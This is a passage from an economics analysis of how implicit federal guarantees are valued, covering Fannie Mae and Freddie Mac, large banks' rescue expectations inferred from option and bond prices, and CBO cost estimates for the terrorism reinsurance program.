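Fannie Mae commissioned the lowest estimate. *Implications of the New Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Risk-based Capital Standard* (Stiglitz, Orszag and Orszag, 2002) based its estimate on a stress test that Congress had ordered in 1992, rather than on yields or share prices.

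The test simulates ten years in which interest rates rise or fall by up to 6 percentage points and stay there, while mortgages across the country lose 9.4 percent. Mortgages made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984 lost that much over ten years. Each company had to hold enough capital to survive this, plus another 30 percent for management and operating risks.

Stiglitz and colleagues reasoned that a company with that much capital could fail only if something at least as bad as the test happened, so its probability of failure had to be lower than the probability of the test's conditions. To estimate the probability of those conditions, they simulated three million possible futures from past data. When the simulations started from recent conditions, interest rates fell as sharply as in the test in only 65 of them and never rose as sharply, and no simulation matched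 the full test.

They took one in 500,000 as an upper limit on the probability. They then assumed that the government would lose every dollar of the debt if the companies failed, so the expected cost of guaranteeing $1 trillion was at most

1/500,000 × $1 trillion = $2 million.

Assuming a total loss made the estimate more cautious, since the companies owned mortgages that would still be worth something. The estimate also assumed that the companies had enough capital to survive the test's conditions, which proved wrong. Their regulator, OFHEO (2002), reported that both passed when it first published results. Fannie Mae had $26.3 billion of capital against a requirement of $20.2 billion, and Freddie Mac had $21.4 billion against $5.7 billion. OFHEO still considered both adequately capitalized in July 2008, two months before the takeover.

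Falling house prices and mortgage defaults ruined the companies without the interest rate movements assumed in the test. Either the credit losses were worse than the test assumed, or the regulator's model underestimated the damage such losses would cause. The simulations could not have revealed either problem. They used more than 40 years of monthly interest rates but fewer than 20 yearly figures for credit losses, so the low probability came mostly from the history of interest rates.

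Running three million simulations also did not show whether the model was right. Suppose there was a 1 percent chance that the test badly overstated the companies' strength, and a 10 percent chance that they would fail if it did. That alone would make the probability of failure one in 1,000. Assuming a total loss, as before, the expected cost would be $1 billion, or 500 times the published figure. Stiglitz and colleagues acknowledged that the model might be wrong but thought the extra 30 percent of capital and the regulator's supervision offered enough protection. They also wrote that the cost would be modest even if they were off by a factor of ten.

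### The takeover in 2008

House prices fell sharply from 2007, and the companies' shares fell with them. In July 2008 Congress allowed the Treasury to put money into both companies, which CBO expected to cost $25 billion. In September the government placed them in conservatorship, meaning their regulator took control while they kept operating. The Treasury agreed to cover any shortfall between their assets and their debts, so the implicit guarantee became a written one. Bondholders lost nothing, but the ordinary shares lost nearly all their value.

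CBO later put the fair-value cost of the rescue at $291 billion. Most of this was for losses on about $5 trillion of mortgages that the companies already held or guaranteed. At market prices, their combined net worth fell from $7 billion in June 2008 to negative $258 billion a year later. CBO attributed the losses in their investment portfolios largely to private securities backed by risky mortgages, including subprime loans to borrowers with poor credit. CBO's *The Budgetary Impact of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* projected that new guarantees would cost another $53 billion between 2011 and 2020.

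A single disaster can show that a model made disasters too unlikely, though it can't show that the model's average over all possible outcomes was wrong. In their 2006 paper, Lucas and McDonald gave only a 0.5 percent chance to ten-year costs above $74 billion for Fannie Mae and above $48 billion for Freddie Mac. They concluded that distress at the companies was unlikely to be costly enough to disrupt financial markets severely, unless the authorities managed a crisis badly. Their second model gave a 5 percent chance to 20-year costs above $165 billion and $112 billion, respectively, which is much closer to what happened. The paper presenting that model used data from 2005 but appeared after the takeover.

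### A profit in cash and a subsidy

The Treasury supported the companies by buying a special class of shares whenever either company's debts exceeded its assets. It paid about $120 billion to Fannie Mae and $71 billion to Freddie Mac, or about $191 billion in total. In return it received dividends of 10 percent a year and the right to buy 79.9 percent of each company's ordinary shares for almost nothing. From 2013 the companies instead paid nearly all their profits as dividends. By 2019, when the government began letting them keep their earnings to build up capital, they had paid the Treasury about $301 billion.

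The Treasury therefore received $110 billion more than it paid and still owned its shares. Interest on what it paid accounts for only a small part of the difference. How, then, could the rescue have been a subsidy?

Suppose a government puts $100 into a failing company. There is a 60 percent chance that the company recovers and pays back $180, and a 40 percent chance that it pays nothing. The average repayment is $108, so the government expects a profit. But the company is most likely to recover if the whole economy does, so the repayment carries market risk. If the risk-neutral probability of recovery is 45 percent, the claim is worth

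0.45 × 180 = $81,

ignoring interest. The government has paid $100 for something worth $81, a subsidy of $19. If the company recovers, the government ends up $80 ahead, but it still paid too much for the risk it took. No private investor would have accepted those terms.

The later profits also depended on continued federal support. Investors bought the companies' securities because the Treasury backed them, so part of each dividend compensated taxpayers for a risk they still carried. Comparing $191 billion with $301 billion counts that compensation but omits the cost of the risk.

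The $110 billion surplus does show that things went much better than 2009 prices implied. CBO made its $291 billion valuation in a crisis, when mortgage buyers were scarce. CBO noted in 2010 that market prices at such times may reflect a few distressed sales, and that analysts can estimate fair value with financial models instead. A valuation of this kind can be reasonable when made and still differ greatly from the eventual cash flows.

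### Plans for an exit

The Trump administration wants to return the companies to private ownership. In May 2025 President Trump said that he was working on taking them public and that the government would keep its implicit guarantees. In August 2026 they were still in conservatorship, and CBO expected them to guarantee $1.0 trillion of mortgages in 2027, at a fair-value cost of $3.9 billion.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee $6.6 trillion of mortgages, about half of the American market, according to *Reprivatizing Fannie and Freddie* (Lucas 2025). Lucas expects federal backing, whether explicit, implicit or a mixture, to continue after a sale because the companies matter so much to the economy.

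If the backing is implicit, the government could sell shares at a high price because buyers would be paying partly for a guarantee that the companies get for free. The proceeds would look like a gain, but taxpayers would still bear the liability. Passmore estimated that the subsidy accounted for about two-thirds of the companies' market value in the early 2000s. An explicit guarantee with a fair fee would lower the sale price, but the government would collect the fee every year.

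A sale could also remove the cost of the guarantee from CBO's projections, which include the companies because the government controls them. CBO has said that if the companies returned to private ownership, it would have to reconsider how to treat them and how to record payments to and from investors.

More capital would reduce the government's liability whether or not the guarantee was explicit. In Lucas and McDonald's first model, lowering target debt from 93 to 91 percent of assets cuts the ten-year value of the guarantee by more than 60 percent. Passmore estimated that fully private versions of the companies would need capital of 8 to 10 percent of their assets, more than double what they had at the time, and would hold far fewer mortgages as investments.

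## Large banks in 2007–2009: a sector guarantee inferred from option prices

Investors expected the government to support Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac specifically, but their expectations about large banks were vaguer. Deposit insurance covered only part of a bank's debt, no law promised anything to bondholders or shareholders, and the government might save the banking system while letting a particular bank fail. In *Too-Systemic-to-Fail*, Kelly, Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh (2016) used that last possibility to measure the support investors expected. They compared the cost of insuring bank shares one bank at a time with the cost of insuring the whole sector at once.

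### Two ways to insure bank shares

Suppose the shares of two banks are worth $50 each. An investor who fears a fall can buy either a basket of two puts, one on each bank with a strike of $40, or a single put with a strike of $80 on an index that contains both banks.

If both shares fall to $30, the basket and the index put each pay $20. If one falls to $30 and the other stays at $50, the basket pays $10, but the index put pays nothing because the index is at $80. The basket never pays less than the index put, so it should never cost less.

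Suppose investors believe the government will step in before the index falls below $70. The index put can then pay at most $10. The basket can still pay $25, for example if one bank falls to $15 while the other rises to $55. Expecting a rescue of the sector therefore lowers the price of the index put more than the price of the basket, which widens the gap between them.

### The index variance formula

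The gap also changes when no one expects a rescue, because the index put depends on how closely bank shares move together. The variance of an index, which is its volatility squared, is

σI² = Σ wi²σi² + Σ wiwjρijσiσj,

where the second sum covers every pair of different banks, counted in both orders. wi is bank i's share of the index, σi is its volatility and ρij is the correlation between banks i and j. If there are n banks of equal size, with the same volatility σ and the same correlation ρ, this becomes

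σI² = σ² × [1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ].

With many banks, the index's volatility is therefore close to σ√ρ. A higher correlation makes the index more volatile and its put more expensive, but doesn't affect the puts on single banks.

The table shows Black-Scholes prices for one-year puts with a strike of 80, when each share and the index stand at 100 and the riskless rate is zero:

| Volatility of each bank | Correlation | Volatility of the index | Basket of puts | Index put | Gap |
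|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.5 | 28% | 6.39 | 3.08 | 3.3 |
| 40% | 0.8 | 36% | 6.39 | 5.15 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 0.5 | 42% | 12.62 | 7.12 | 5.5 |
| 60% | 0.8 | 54% | 12.62 | 10.62 | 2.0 |

Higher volatility widens the gap and higher correlation narrows it. Both usually rise in a financial crisis. From the first row to the last, the price of the basket doubles, but the price of the index put more than triples and the gap shrinks.

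### Option prices from 2003 to 2009

Kelly and colleagues used daily option prices from January 2003 to June 2009 for every company in the S&P 500 index of large American companies and for funds that track its nine sectors. They chose one-year index options with roughly a 25 percent chance of paying out, and matched the combined strikes of the single-company options to the index strike. They made the same comparison for call options, which pay when shares rise. These are the gaps, in cents per dollar insured:

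| | Average, January 2003 to July 2007 | Average, August 2007 to June 2009 | Highest in the second period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts, financial sector | 1.4 | 4.6 | 12.4 |
| Puts, other sectors | 2.4 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| Calls, financial sector | 1.6 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Calls, other sectors | 2.4 | 2.9 | 4.2 |

The put gap for financial companies peaked on March 9, 2009, when the basket of puts cost 69 percent more than the index put. The gap for calls hardly changed, as one would expect if investors were counting on a rescue, because a rescue would limit losses without adding to gains.

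Over the same period, the average correlation between financial shares rose from 0.49 to 0.67, which should have narrowed the gap. But the volatility of the sector index also rose, from 15 to 68 percent a year, so Kelly and colleagues needed a model to work out the combined effect. With volatilities taken from call prices and correlations measured from share returns, the Black-Scholes model predicted that the put gap would widen by 1.3 cents, but it widened by 3.2 cents. A model that also allows for sudden crashes predicted 1.2 cents.

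### From the gap to a dollar value

Kelly and colleagues then added a government guarantee to the crash model. The guarantee puts a floor under the sector index but leaves each bank exposed to its own losses. The floor that best fitted the option prices was 36 percent below the index's starting value, meaning investors thought the government would not let the sector lose more than that in a year. With the floor, the model predicted that the put gap would widen by 2.8 cents, close to the actual increase. Fitted to the same prices without a floor, the model predicted an increase of only 0.6 cents.

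They valued the guarantee by removing the floor and keeping all the other estimates. The index put then cost 26.6 cents per dollar insured instead of 7.2 cents. Applied to the whole sector, the difference of 19.4 cents came to $282 billion, or 16.4 percent of the market value of its shares. This is the value of the protection to shareholders, excluding what bondholders gained, and is not a forecast of federal rescue spending.

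Kelly and colleagues call the $282 billion figure coarse and describe it both as an average for the whole sample and as an average for the crisis. The 7.2 cents fits the whole sample better, because in the model the index put averaged 5.1 cents before the crisis and 12.2 cents during it. If the figure is a whole-sample average, most of the days it covers were calm, and the value in the worst months could have been quite different.

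The estimate also depends on how far bank shares would have fallen without a rescue, which can't be inferred from index options if investors expect the government to stop the fall. The model instead assumes that sector-wide and single-bank crashes have the same range of sizes. In their 2011 working paper, Kelly and colleagues used a different model and attributed as much as half of the sector's value during the crisis to the guarantee. The evidence that the put gap was abnormally wide is therefore much stronger than any estimate of what the guarantee was worth.

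### Announcements and the technology crash

If expected rescues caused the gap, it should have moved when the government changed its plans. Kelly and colleagues picked seven announcements that made a rescue of shareholders more likely and seven that made it less likely. They measured the part of the gap that their model could not explain, relative to other sectors. This part rose by an average of 0.75 cents in the five days after the favorable announcements and fell by 0.89 cents after the unfavorable ones. These changes were 31 and 38 percent of the average gap.

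The largest rise, 2.9 cents, followed the March 2009 launch of a Federal Reserve program to revive lending backed by consumer and business loans. The largest fall followed the Treasury's announcement on October 14, 2008 that it would invest up to $250 billion in banks. The investment was a rescue, but it diluted the existing shareholders because the Treasury would receive preferred shares in return.

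Fourteen events from a single crisis is a small sample, and some of the five-day periods overlap. For example, the House of Representatives rejected the bank rescue bill on September 29, 2008 (an unfavorable event), and passed a revised bill on October 3 (a favorable one).

The technology crash of the early 2000s is a good comparison because investors had no reason to expect a rescue. The technology index lost 82 percent of its value from peak to trough, almost the same as the financial index's 83 percent. The put gap for technology companies averaged 5.6 cents, more than for banks in the later crisis. But Black-Scholes predicted a gap of 6.1 cents from the volatility and correlation of technology shares, which accounts for the whole gap without a guarantee.

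Kelly and colleagues also fitted the guarantee model to the other eight sectors. The floor significantly improved the fit in only one, consumer discretionary, which includes the carmakers the government rescued.

### Rival explanations

Index puts on banks may also have been cheap because they pay out when the financial system is collapsing, and buyers worried that the sellers wouldn't be able to pay. Kelly and colleagues reply that a clearing house with a AAA credit rating guaranteed the options and made sellers top up their collateral every day, though a buyer might still have doubted that the clearing house would survive. The rescue announcements are better evidence against this explanation. They should have reassured buyers and made index puts more expensive relative to the basket, but the puts became cheaper.

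The second explanation, that index puts were cheap because they were hard to trade, fits the evidence poorly. Financial index puts were easier to trade than those of other sectors and became more so during the crisis. The gap also remained large after Kelly and colleagues allowed for the difference between buying and selling prices.

Limits on short selling, which is a way to bet on a falling share price, probably don't explain the gap, though they might have pushed investors into buying puts on single banks. The gap started to widen in August 2007, more than a year before regulators banned short sales of about 800 financial stocks. The ban lasted only from September 19 to October 8, 2008, and exempted the dealers who sell options. The gap also had almost no correlation with the fees that short sellers paid to borrow shares.

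Investors may also pay extra for protection against a rise in correlation, because diversification then fails when they most need it. This correlation risk premium makes index puts more expensive and so narrows the gap. Greater fear of crashes also narrows it. When Kelly and colleagues raised risk aversion in their crash model from 0 to 5, the predicted widening shrank from 1.2 to 0.3 cents.

The variance formula can also be solved for the correlation implied by option prices. For financial puts, the implied correlation fell from 0.71 before the crisis to 0.67 during it, even though the actual correlation between the shares rose. A higher price for correlation risk would have raised the implied correlation instead.

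### What the method requires

An analyst needs traded options on each firm and on the group as a whole, with similar strikes and maturities, and enough share price history to measure correlations. The analyst also needs prices from before the crisis to show the normal gap. Large American banks easily meet these requirements, but using the method for a handful of AI developers would require suitable options on each developer and on the group.

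Investors must also believe that the government will act and that it will protect the group more reliably than individual banks. If they expected it to rescue every troubled bank, the basket would become cheap too, and the gap might not widen. Because the options are on shares, the method detects only support that helps shareholders. A guarantee that paid creditors or injured third parties but left shareholders with nothing could be worth a great deal without affecting the gap.

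An expected rescue also distorts the prices that other valuation methods use. Ruud inferred the risk of banks' assets from their share prices, as Lucas and McDonald did for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. If shares are steadier because investors expect help, an analyst using this method can underestimate the government's risk. Kelly and colleagues warn that crash insurance may become cheaper just as a rescue becomes more likely, so the danger would appear to be falling when it is rising.

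### Estimates from bank debt

Bondholders usually gain more from a rescue than shareholders do, so much of the research on the implicit guarantee uses the price of bank debt. In *The End of Market Discipline?*, Acharya, Anginer and Warburton (2016) studied American bonds traded between 1990 and 2012. Riskier financial companies generally paid higher interest, but risk made little difference for the largest ones. Companies outside finance showed no such pattern by size. In a later version with more recent data, Acharya and Anginer found that the difference between large and small financial companies disappeared after 2012.

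By then the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 had given American regulators the power to impose losses on a failing bank's creditors. One way to do this is a bail-in, which turns part of the bank's debt into shares so that creditors, instead of taxpayers, recapitalize it.

Large banks' borrowing costs stayed high after the crisis. The Financial Services Forum, a trade group for the largest American banks, reports that the yearly price of credit default swaps on those banks rose from about 0.25 percent of the debt in 2007 to about 1 percent in 2022. These swaps are contracts that pay if a borrower defaults. The Forum argues that the banks no longer have an implicit guarantee. The banks had much more capital than before the crisis, so one might expect the price to have fallen. Either investors thought the banks were still likely to fail, or they expected creditors to get less help if a bank failed.

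### Riskier banks or a smaller guarantee

Sarin and Summers (2016), in *Understanding Bank Risk through Market Measures*, favored the first explanation. Under the shortcut Ruud used, share volatility is proportional to the ratio of assets to equity, so doubling a bank's equity without changing its assets should halve its share volatility, for example from 30 to 15 percent.

Sarin and Summers looked for such a fall at the six largest American banks, 50 midsize ones and large banks abroad. They checked share volatility, option prices, credit default swaps and several other measures, and found that risk was no lower than before the crisis and perhaps somewhat higher. Bulow (2016), in *Comments on Sarin and Summers (2016)*, restates the result as a finding that the risk-neutral probability of the major banks losing all their equity was at least about as high as in 2007.

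Sarin and Summers attributed this mainly to banks' loss of franchise value, the part of a share price that reflects expected future profits. Official capital ratios leave this out, so a bank can meet a stricter capital requirement while the market value of its equity shrinks relative to its assets. They were not sure that investors had become less confident of rescues.

Atkeson, d'Avernas and colleagues (2018), in *Government Guarantees and the Valuation of American Banks*, looked at the same fall in market value and reached a different conclusion. They split the ratio of a bank's market value to its book value into franchise value and the value of government guarantees. They found that much of the ratio's variation over time came from the guarantees, so part of the fall that looked like lost profits would instead reflect a smaller subsidy.

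### How likely a rescue is

Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, found that large banks paid about 170 percent more for wholesale debt after the crisis than before it, after controlling for the risk of insolvency. In an earlier version, Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2019) started from a simple relationship:

S = p × L × (1 − π).

S is the extra interest that creditors demand, p is the risk-neutral probability of insolvency, L is the share of their money that creditors lose without a rescue, and π is the probability of a rescue if the bank becomes insolvent. If S doubles while p and L stay the same, the probability of no rescue, 1 − π, must also double.

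π can't be calculated from the formula alone, because L is hard to estimate for large banks. In the 2019 version, Berndt and colleagues therefore had to assume a rescue probability for the years after the crisis. Assuming 20 percent gave an estimate of 63 percent for the years before the crisis, and assuming zero gave 49 percent. Under either assumption, the probability of no rescue roughly doubled. In *Still Too Big to Fail?*, Duffie (2020) gave a similar example in which the rescue probability fell from 65 to about 20 percent. He also estimated that the subsidy to the banks' borrowing had made up about 31 percent of their market value before the crisis.

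The published version fits a more detailed model to the debt, share and option prices of six banks and gives very different probabilities. According to the American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025), investors saw about a 95 percent chance of a rescue before the crisis and an 80 to 90 percent chance afterwards, with an average of about 87 percent.

In both versions, the probability of no rescue at least doubled, but the implied savings for taxpayers are very different. If the risk of insolvency and the losses stay the same, the government's expected cost is proportional to π, so a fall in π from 63 to 20 percent would cut that cost by about two-thirds, while a fall from 95 to 87 percent would cut it by less than a tenth. There is good evidence that creditors became less confident of a rescue, but it doesn't establish how much of the guarantee remains.

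Falasconi (2025), in *Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads*, uses put options on a bank's shares to estimate its risk-neutral probability of default, then compares this with the price of its default swaps to estimate the share of their money that creditors expect to lose if the bank defaults. That share was about 10 percent before the crisis, about 40 percent during it, near 30 percent for much of the 2010s and still around 20 percent in 2020. The probability of default, however, returned to its pre-crisis level.

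Creditors could also expect larger losses because banks' assets had worsened. Falasconi used a model of the banking system to separate this effect from that of lower expectations of a rescue. The extra interest on large banks' unsecured debt was 0.34 percentage points higher after 2010 than before 2008. In the model, lower expectations of a rescue added 0.28 points and weaker banks added 0.18, while stricter capital rules subtracted 0.12. Sarin and Summers may therefore have been right that banks' underlying businesses had weakened, but the change in expected rescues had a larger effect on borrowing costs.

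Investors had little experience to base these expectations on. Duffie noted in 2020 that no government had yet tried a bail-in on an extremely large bank, and he left open whether governments would have the resolve to use one when the next such bank neared failure.

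## Terrorism reinsurance: estimating a subsidy without a premium

Analysts could infer the value of bank rescues from the prices of shares, options and bonds, but they have no similar data for the federal terrorism insurance program. Insurers pay no premium for it, nobody trades a security tied to it, and no attack has triggered a payment since it began in 2002. CBO still has to estimate its cost when Congress extends it.

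The attacks of September 11, 2001 caused about $44 billion of insured losses, in 2014 dollars. Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, paid for most of them. CBO reports that reinsurers then virtually stopped covering terrorism, so ordinary insurers raised their prices and offered much less coverage. Congress worried that developers in high-risk areas would not be able to finance new buildings. It passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) as a three-year measure and has extended it four times, most recently through the end of 2027.

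### An attack passing through the layers

TRIA requires insurers to offer terrorism coverage on commercial property and casualty policies, which include workers' compensation and most liability insurance. The government reinsures part of that coverage without charging a premium. It pays only if the Treasury Secretary certifies that an act of terrorism caused more than $5 million of insured losses. Courts can't review that decision. The Treasury confirmed in 2016 that the program covers cyberterrorism, but attacks by criminal groups or foreign states don't count.

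Under the rules for 2026, federal payments begin only if insured losses exceed $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums in the covered lines. Above the deductible, the insurer pays 20 percent of its losses and the government pays 80 percent. Once total losses reach $100 billion, neither has to pay any more, and policyholders bear the rest.

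The government then recovers some of its money through a surcharge on everyone who buys commercial property and casualty insurance, including businesses without terrorism coverage. How much it recovers depends on the aggregate retention amount, which is the average of all insurers' combined deductibles over the previous three years. It was $42.7 billion in 2022 and rises with premiums. The Treasury takes the smaller of that amount and total insured losses, subtracts what insurers have paid, and must collect 140 percent of the difference. It may also recover payments for losses above the retention amount, but CBO assumes it wouldn't.

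CBO works through an attack in 2022 that causes $50.4 billion of insured losses, about as much as September 11. If the damage is concentrated among a few insurers with combined deductibles of $11.45 billion, insurers pay, in billions of dollars,

11.45 + 0.2 × (50.4 − 11.45) = 19.2.

The government pays the other $31.2 billion. The table compares this with an attack of the same size that affects many more insurers, and with a concentrated attack that reaches the $100 billion cap. Amounts are in billions of dollars:

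| | $50.4 billion, few insurers | $50.4 billion, many insurers | $100 billion, few insurers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers pay | 19.2 | 37.1 | 29.2 |
| Government pays | 31.2 | 13.3 | 70.8 |
| Federal payments it must recoup | 23.5 | 5.6 | 13.5 |
| Surcharges at 140 percent | 32.9 | 7.8 | 19.0 |
| Federal payments it need not recoup | 7.7 | 7.7 | 57.3 |

How the losses are spread among insurers greatly affects the government's initial payment, but in the $50.4 billion attacks it doesn't affect the amount the government isn't required to recoup. That amount depends on how far losses exceed $42.7 billion. Doubling the size of the attack multiplies that amount by more than seven.

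### Averaging over attacks that have not happened

CBO had no claims to study when it estimated the cost of a Senate bill, S. 2244, in *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2014* (2014), so it consulted insurance actuaries and reviewed the models that insurers use to set terrorism premiums. These models resemble those for hurricanes and earthquakes. They list possible targets, estimate the damage from different kinds of attack, and assign a frequency to each attack. For terrorism, many of the frequencies come from foiled plots and from experts' opinions about what terrorists want and are able to do.

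The result is a probability for every size of loss, including a large probability of no loss. CBO removes losses below the trigger and above the cap, subtracts deductibles and co-payments, and averages what is left. It then spreads the federal payments over several years, because insurers and policyholders can dispute claims long after a disaster.

CBO estimated that insured losses covered by the program would average about $2.1 billion a year, although they would be far lower in most years. Nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks accounted for about $650 million of that average. Most policies exclude these attacks, but workers' compensation insurance has to cover them. The government's share of the total averaged about $570 million, or 27 percent. Most of the expected loss therefore falls in the insurers' layers, even though the government's layers contain most of the extreme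 losses.

CBO's estimates have changed a good deal over the years. In 2006, Insurance Journal (2006) reported that CBO expected the two-year extension just passed to cost $1.5 billion over ten years. These are the later estimates, in billions of dollars, with savings as negative numbers:

| Legislation | Spending | Net revenue from surcharges | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill to expand the program, 2007 | 10.4 | 2.0 | 8.4 |
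| Seven-year extension enacted in 2007 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 1.0 |
| S. 2244, seven years, June 2014 | 3.5 | 4.0 | −0.5 |
| S. 2244, six years, December 2014 | 3.0 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Extension enacted in January 2015 | 3.1 | 3.5 | −0.4 |

The figures for the 2007 extension cover all years, while the other figures cover ten years. The first row comes from the Consumer Federation of America's *CBO Estimate Finds Terrorism Insurance Expansion Would Cost Taxpayers Tens of Billions* (2007), which also reports that the House bill would have led to another $13.7 billion of spending after 2017. The last row comes from Torregrosa, Beider and Willie's *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk in 2015 and Beyond* (2015).

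Projected spending fell by more than half between the 2007 extension and the 2014 estimates, though the change was not based on new data on actual claims. CBO's *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk*, written just after the program briefly lapsed at the end of 2014, reports that the agency's estimates of expected losses had fallen, in line with those of some commercial modelers. Congress was also planning to reduce the federal share of losses above the deductible from 85 to 80 percent.

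### Where the saving comes from

The program appears to save money because the Treasury must collect more than it pays out. A surcharge also reduces the taxable income of the businesses that pay it, so the government loses about 25 cents of income and payroll tax for every dollar it collects. At today's rate of 140 percent, each dollar of federal payments that the Treasury has to recoup brings in

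1.40 × 0.75 = $1.05.

The government gains 5 cents on each dollar of payments that it recoups, but loses the full dollar on payments that it never recoups. CBO calculated that if the government recouped only 100 percent, the December 2014 bill would have cost about $900 million instead of saving a small amount.

In the June 2014 estimate, the surcharge rate was 135.5 percent and CBO expected surcharges of $5.4 billion before the tax loss. Dividing $5.4 billion by 1.355 gives $4.0 billion, equal to expected federal spending over the life of the program, so CBO must have expected the Treasury to recoup nearly everything it paid. Attacks too large for the Treasury to recover all its spending made almost no difference to the average, because CBO assumed that anything on the scale of September 11 would happen "very rarely, if at all."

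The example below uses invented probabilities to show how much depends on that assumption. The first attack hits insurers with combined deductibles of $2 billion, and the other two are the concentrated attacks from the earlier table.

| Insured loss | Chance in a year | Government's net result | Contribution to the yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.89% | 0 | 0 |
| $10 billion | 5% | gains $0.32 billion | gain of $16.0 million |
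| $50.4 billion | 0.1% | loses $6.5 billion | loss of $6.5 million |
| $100 billion | 0.01% | loses $56.6 billion | loss of $5.7 million |

In this example, the government saves an average of about $4 million a year. If the chance of the largest attack is one in 5,000 instead of one in 10,000, the saving becomes a cost of about $2 million. Two decades without a covered attack is too little evidence to distinguish between those probabilities. The largest attack accounts for only 2 percent of average federal spending, so a model could predict spending quite well and still be wrong about whether the government saves or loses money.

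### Cash, accrual and the chance of a waiver

The ten-year saving depends partly on where the budget window ends. CBO projected that the June 2014 bill would save $460 million through 2024 and add $460 million of spending after that. All the surcharges would have come in by then, so the bill would produce no net saving over the program's life.

Beider and Torregrosa (2020), in the CBO working paper *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk and Its Effects on the Budget*, consider how accrual measures would change such estimates. Spending and revenue each have a present value of about $3.3 billion when CBO's 2014 projections are discounted at 3 percent and the late spending is placed in 2026, so the program breaks even. The law doesn't explicitly require the Treasury to charge interest, but because of the deadlines for collecting the surcharges, the money comes in about as early, on average,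 as it goes out.

CBO found that giving the Treasury ten years after an attack to collect the surcharges would raise the ten-year cost of the December 2014 bill by about $1 billion but leave its cost over all years roughly the same.

A more serious problem is that Congress might cancel the surcharges. Beider and Torregrosa conclude that the program saves money on average under current law, but warn that it could have a net cost if an attack led to a change in policy. The Congressional Research Service's September 2025 testimony to Congress, *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, notes that the Treasury must finish its mandatory collections by 2029. After a concentrated $50.4 billion attack in 2026, it would have about three years to collect $32.9 billion. Based on the 2022 retention amount, the surcharges would be about 5 percent of commercial premiums each year,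 and many of the businesses paying them would have no terrorism coverage.

CBO suspects policymakers might hesitate to collect this much, especially in a weak economy. If Congress canceled the surcharges after that attack, the government's net cost would rise from $6.5 billion to $31.2 billion. With even a one-in-four chance of cancellation, the June 2014 bill would have had an expected cost of about $1 billion instead of breaking even.

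### What a reinsurer would charge

CBO's estimates of federal insurance costs also leave out any charge for risk. A private reinsurer would want a premium that covers its expected losses and provides a return on the capital it sets aside to pay claims. That return makes up a larger share of the premium as the loss becomes less likely.

Suppose investors put up $100 to cover a loss that would take all of it, and want to earn 4 percent a year more than the riskless rate after allowing for expected losses. If the chance of the loss is p, they charge 100p + 4, and the ratio of price to expected loss is

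1 + 0.04/p.

| Chance of the loss in a year | Expected loss | Price | Price divided by expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10.00 | $14.00 | 1.4 |
| 2% | $2.00 | $6.00 | 3 |
| 1% | $1.00 | $5.00 | 5 |
| 0.1% | $0.10 | $4.10 | 41 |

CBO's loss multiples for corporate bonds follow the same pattern, probably because of market risk. Catastrophe insurance can follow that pattern even without market risk, because someone has to keep the money available whether or not a disaster happens.

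The federal flood insurance program has bought such protection since 2017, so its prices are public. From 2017 to 2022 it paid reinsurers between $150 million and $235 million a year for coverage that could pay out $1.0 billion to $1.5 billion after a single flood. It also sells catastrophe bonds, which pay buyers a higher interest rate but cost them some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs. In 2022 it paid $61 million in first-year premiums for bonds that covered part of the losses between $6 billion and $10 billion from a named storm. The maximum payout works out to $450 million, so the first-year premiums were 13.6 percent of the coverage.

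If investors had a 10 percent chance of losing everything each year, 13.6 percent would be 1.4 times the expected loss, or 2.7 times if the chance was 5 percent. The claims don't show which chance is closer to the true one. Hurricane Harvey triggered a payment of just over $1 billion in 2017, and no other flood had triggered one by September 2022. The reinsurers collected between $0.9 billion and $1.4 billion in premiums over the six years, so they may have made a large profit or roughly broken even.

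CBO notes that catastrophe bonds appeal to investors because floods have little to do with the economy or the stock market. Under the theory behind fair value, investors should therefore charge little more than the expected loss. CBO gives several reasons they may charge more, including the legal cost of issuing the bonds and a "novelty premium" for unfamiliar risks. It expects that premium to shrink as the market grows.

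Reinsurance prices can therefore overstate what terrorism risk costs taxpayers. The Treasury can borrow after an attack, so it doesn't have to set aside capital in advance. But a large attack would probably hurt the economy, which justifies some charge for market risk. CBO's expected-value estimates don't include one.

### Who gets the subsidy

The least controversial measure of the subsidy is the premium that would cover expected federal payments if there were no surcharges. CBO estimated this premium at $570 million a year in 2014. *CBO confirms private insurers could take on way more terrorism risk*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes a slightly different CBO figure of nearly $600 million, which rises to about $800 million because premiums, like surcharges, would reduce other tax revenue.

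A private price would be higher than expected losses. In the concentrated attacks, taxpayers are exposed to as much as $57.3 billion between the retention amount and the cap. Investors who backed that whole layer with capital and wanted an extra 4 percent a year would charge about $2.3 billion a year on top of expected losses, however unlikely they thought an attack was. This illustrative figure is probably too high, because a reinsurer that also covers earthquakes and storms can back several risks with the same capital. Even so, the guarantee could be worth several times the average payout.

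Insurers receive the reinsurance, but much of the benefit reaches their customers through lower prices. Terrorism coverage made up only 3 percent of property and casualty premiums in 2021, and around 90 percent of firms bought it. Firms paid about $3.7 billion for it in 2019, more than twice the roughly $1.5 billion a year that insurers could expect to pay in claims, based on CBO's 2014 figures. Some of the gap covers expenses, but insurers still seem to charge well above expected losses for the risk they keep.

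The surcharge creates a second subsidy, which doesn't appear in the federal budget. A warehouse owner in a small town would help repay the government for an attack on a Manhattan office tower. CBO points out that this holds down premiums for high-risk properties and weakens their owners' incentive to reduce the risk, for example by moving or adding safety features. CBO found little evidence of how much difference this has made.

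### Could private capital replace the program?

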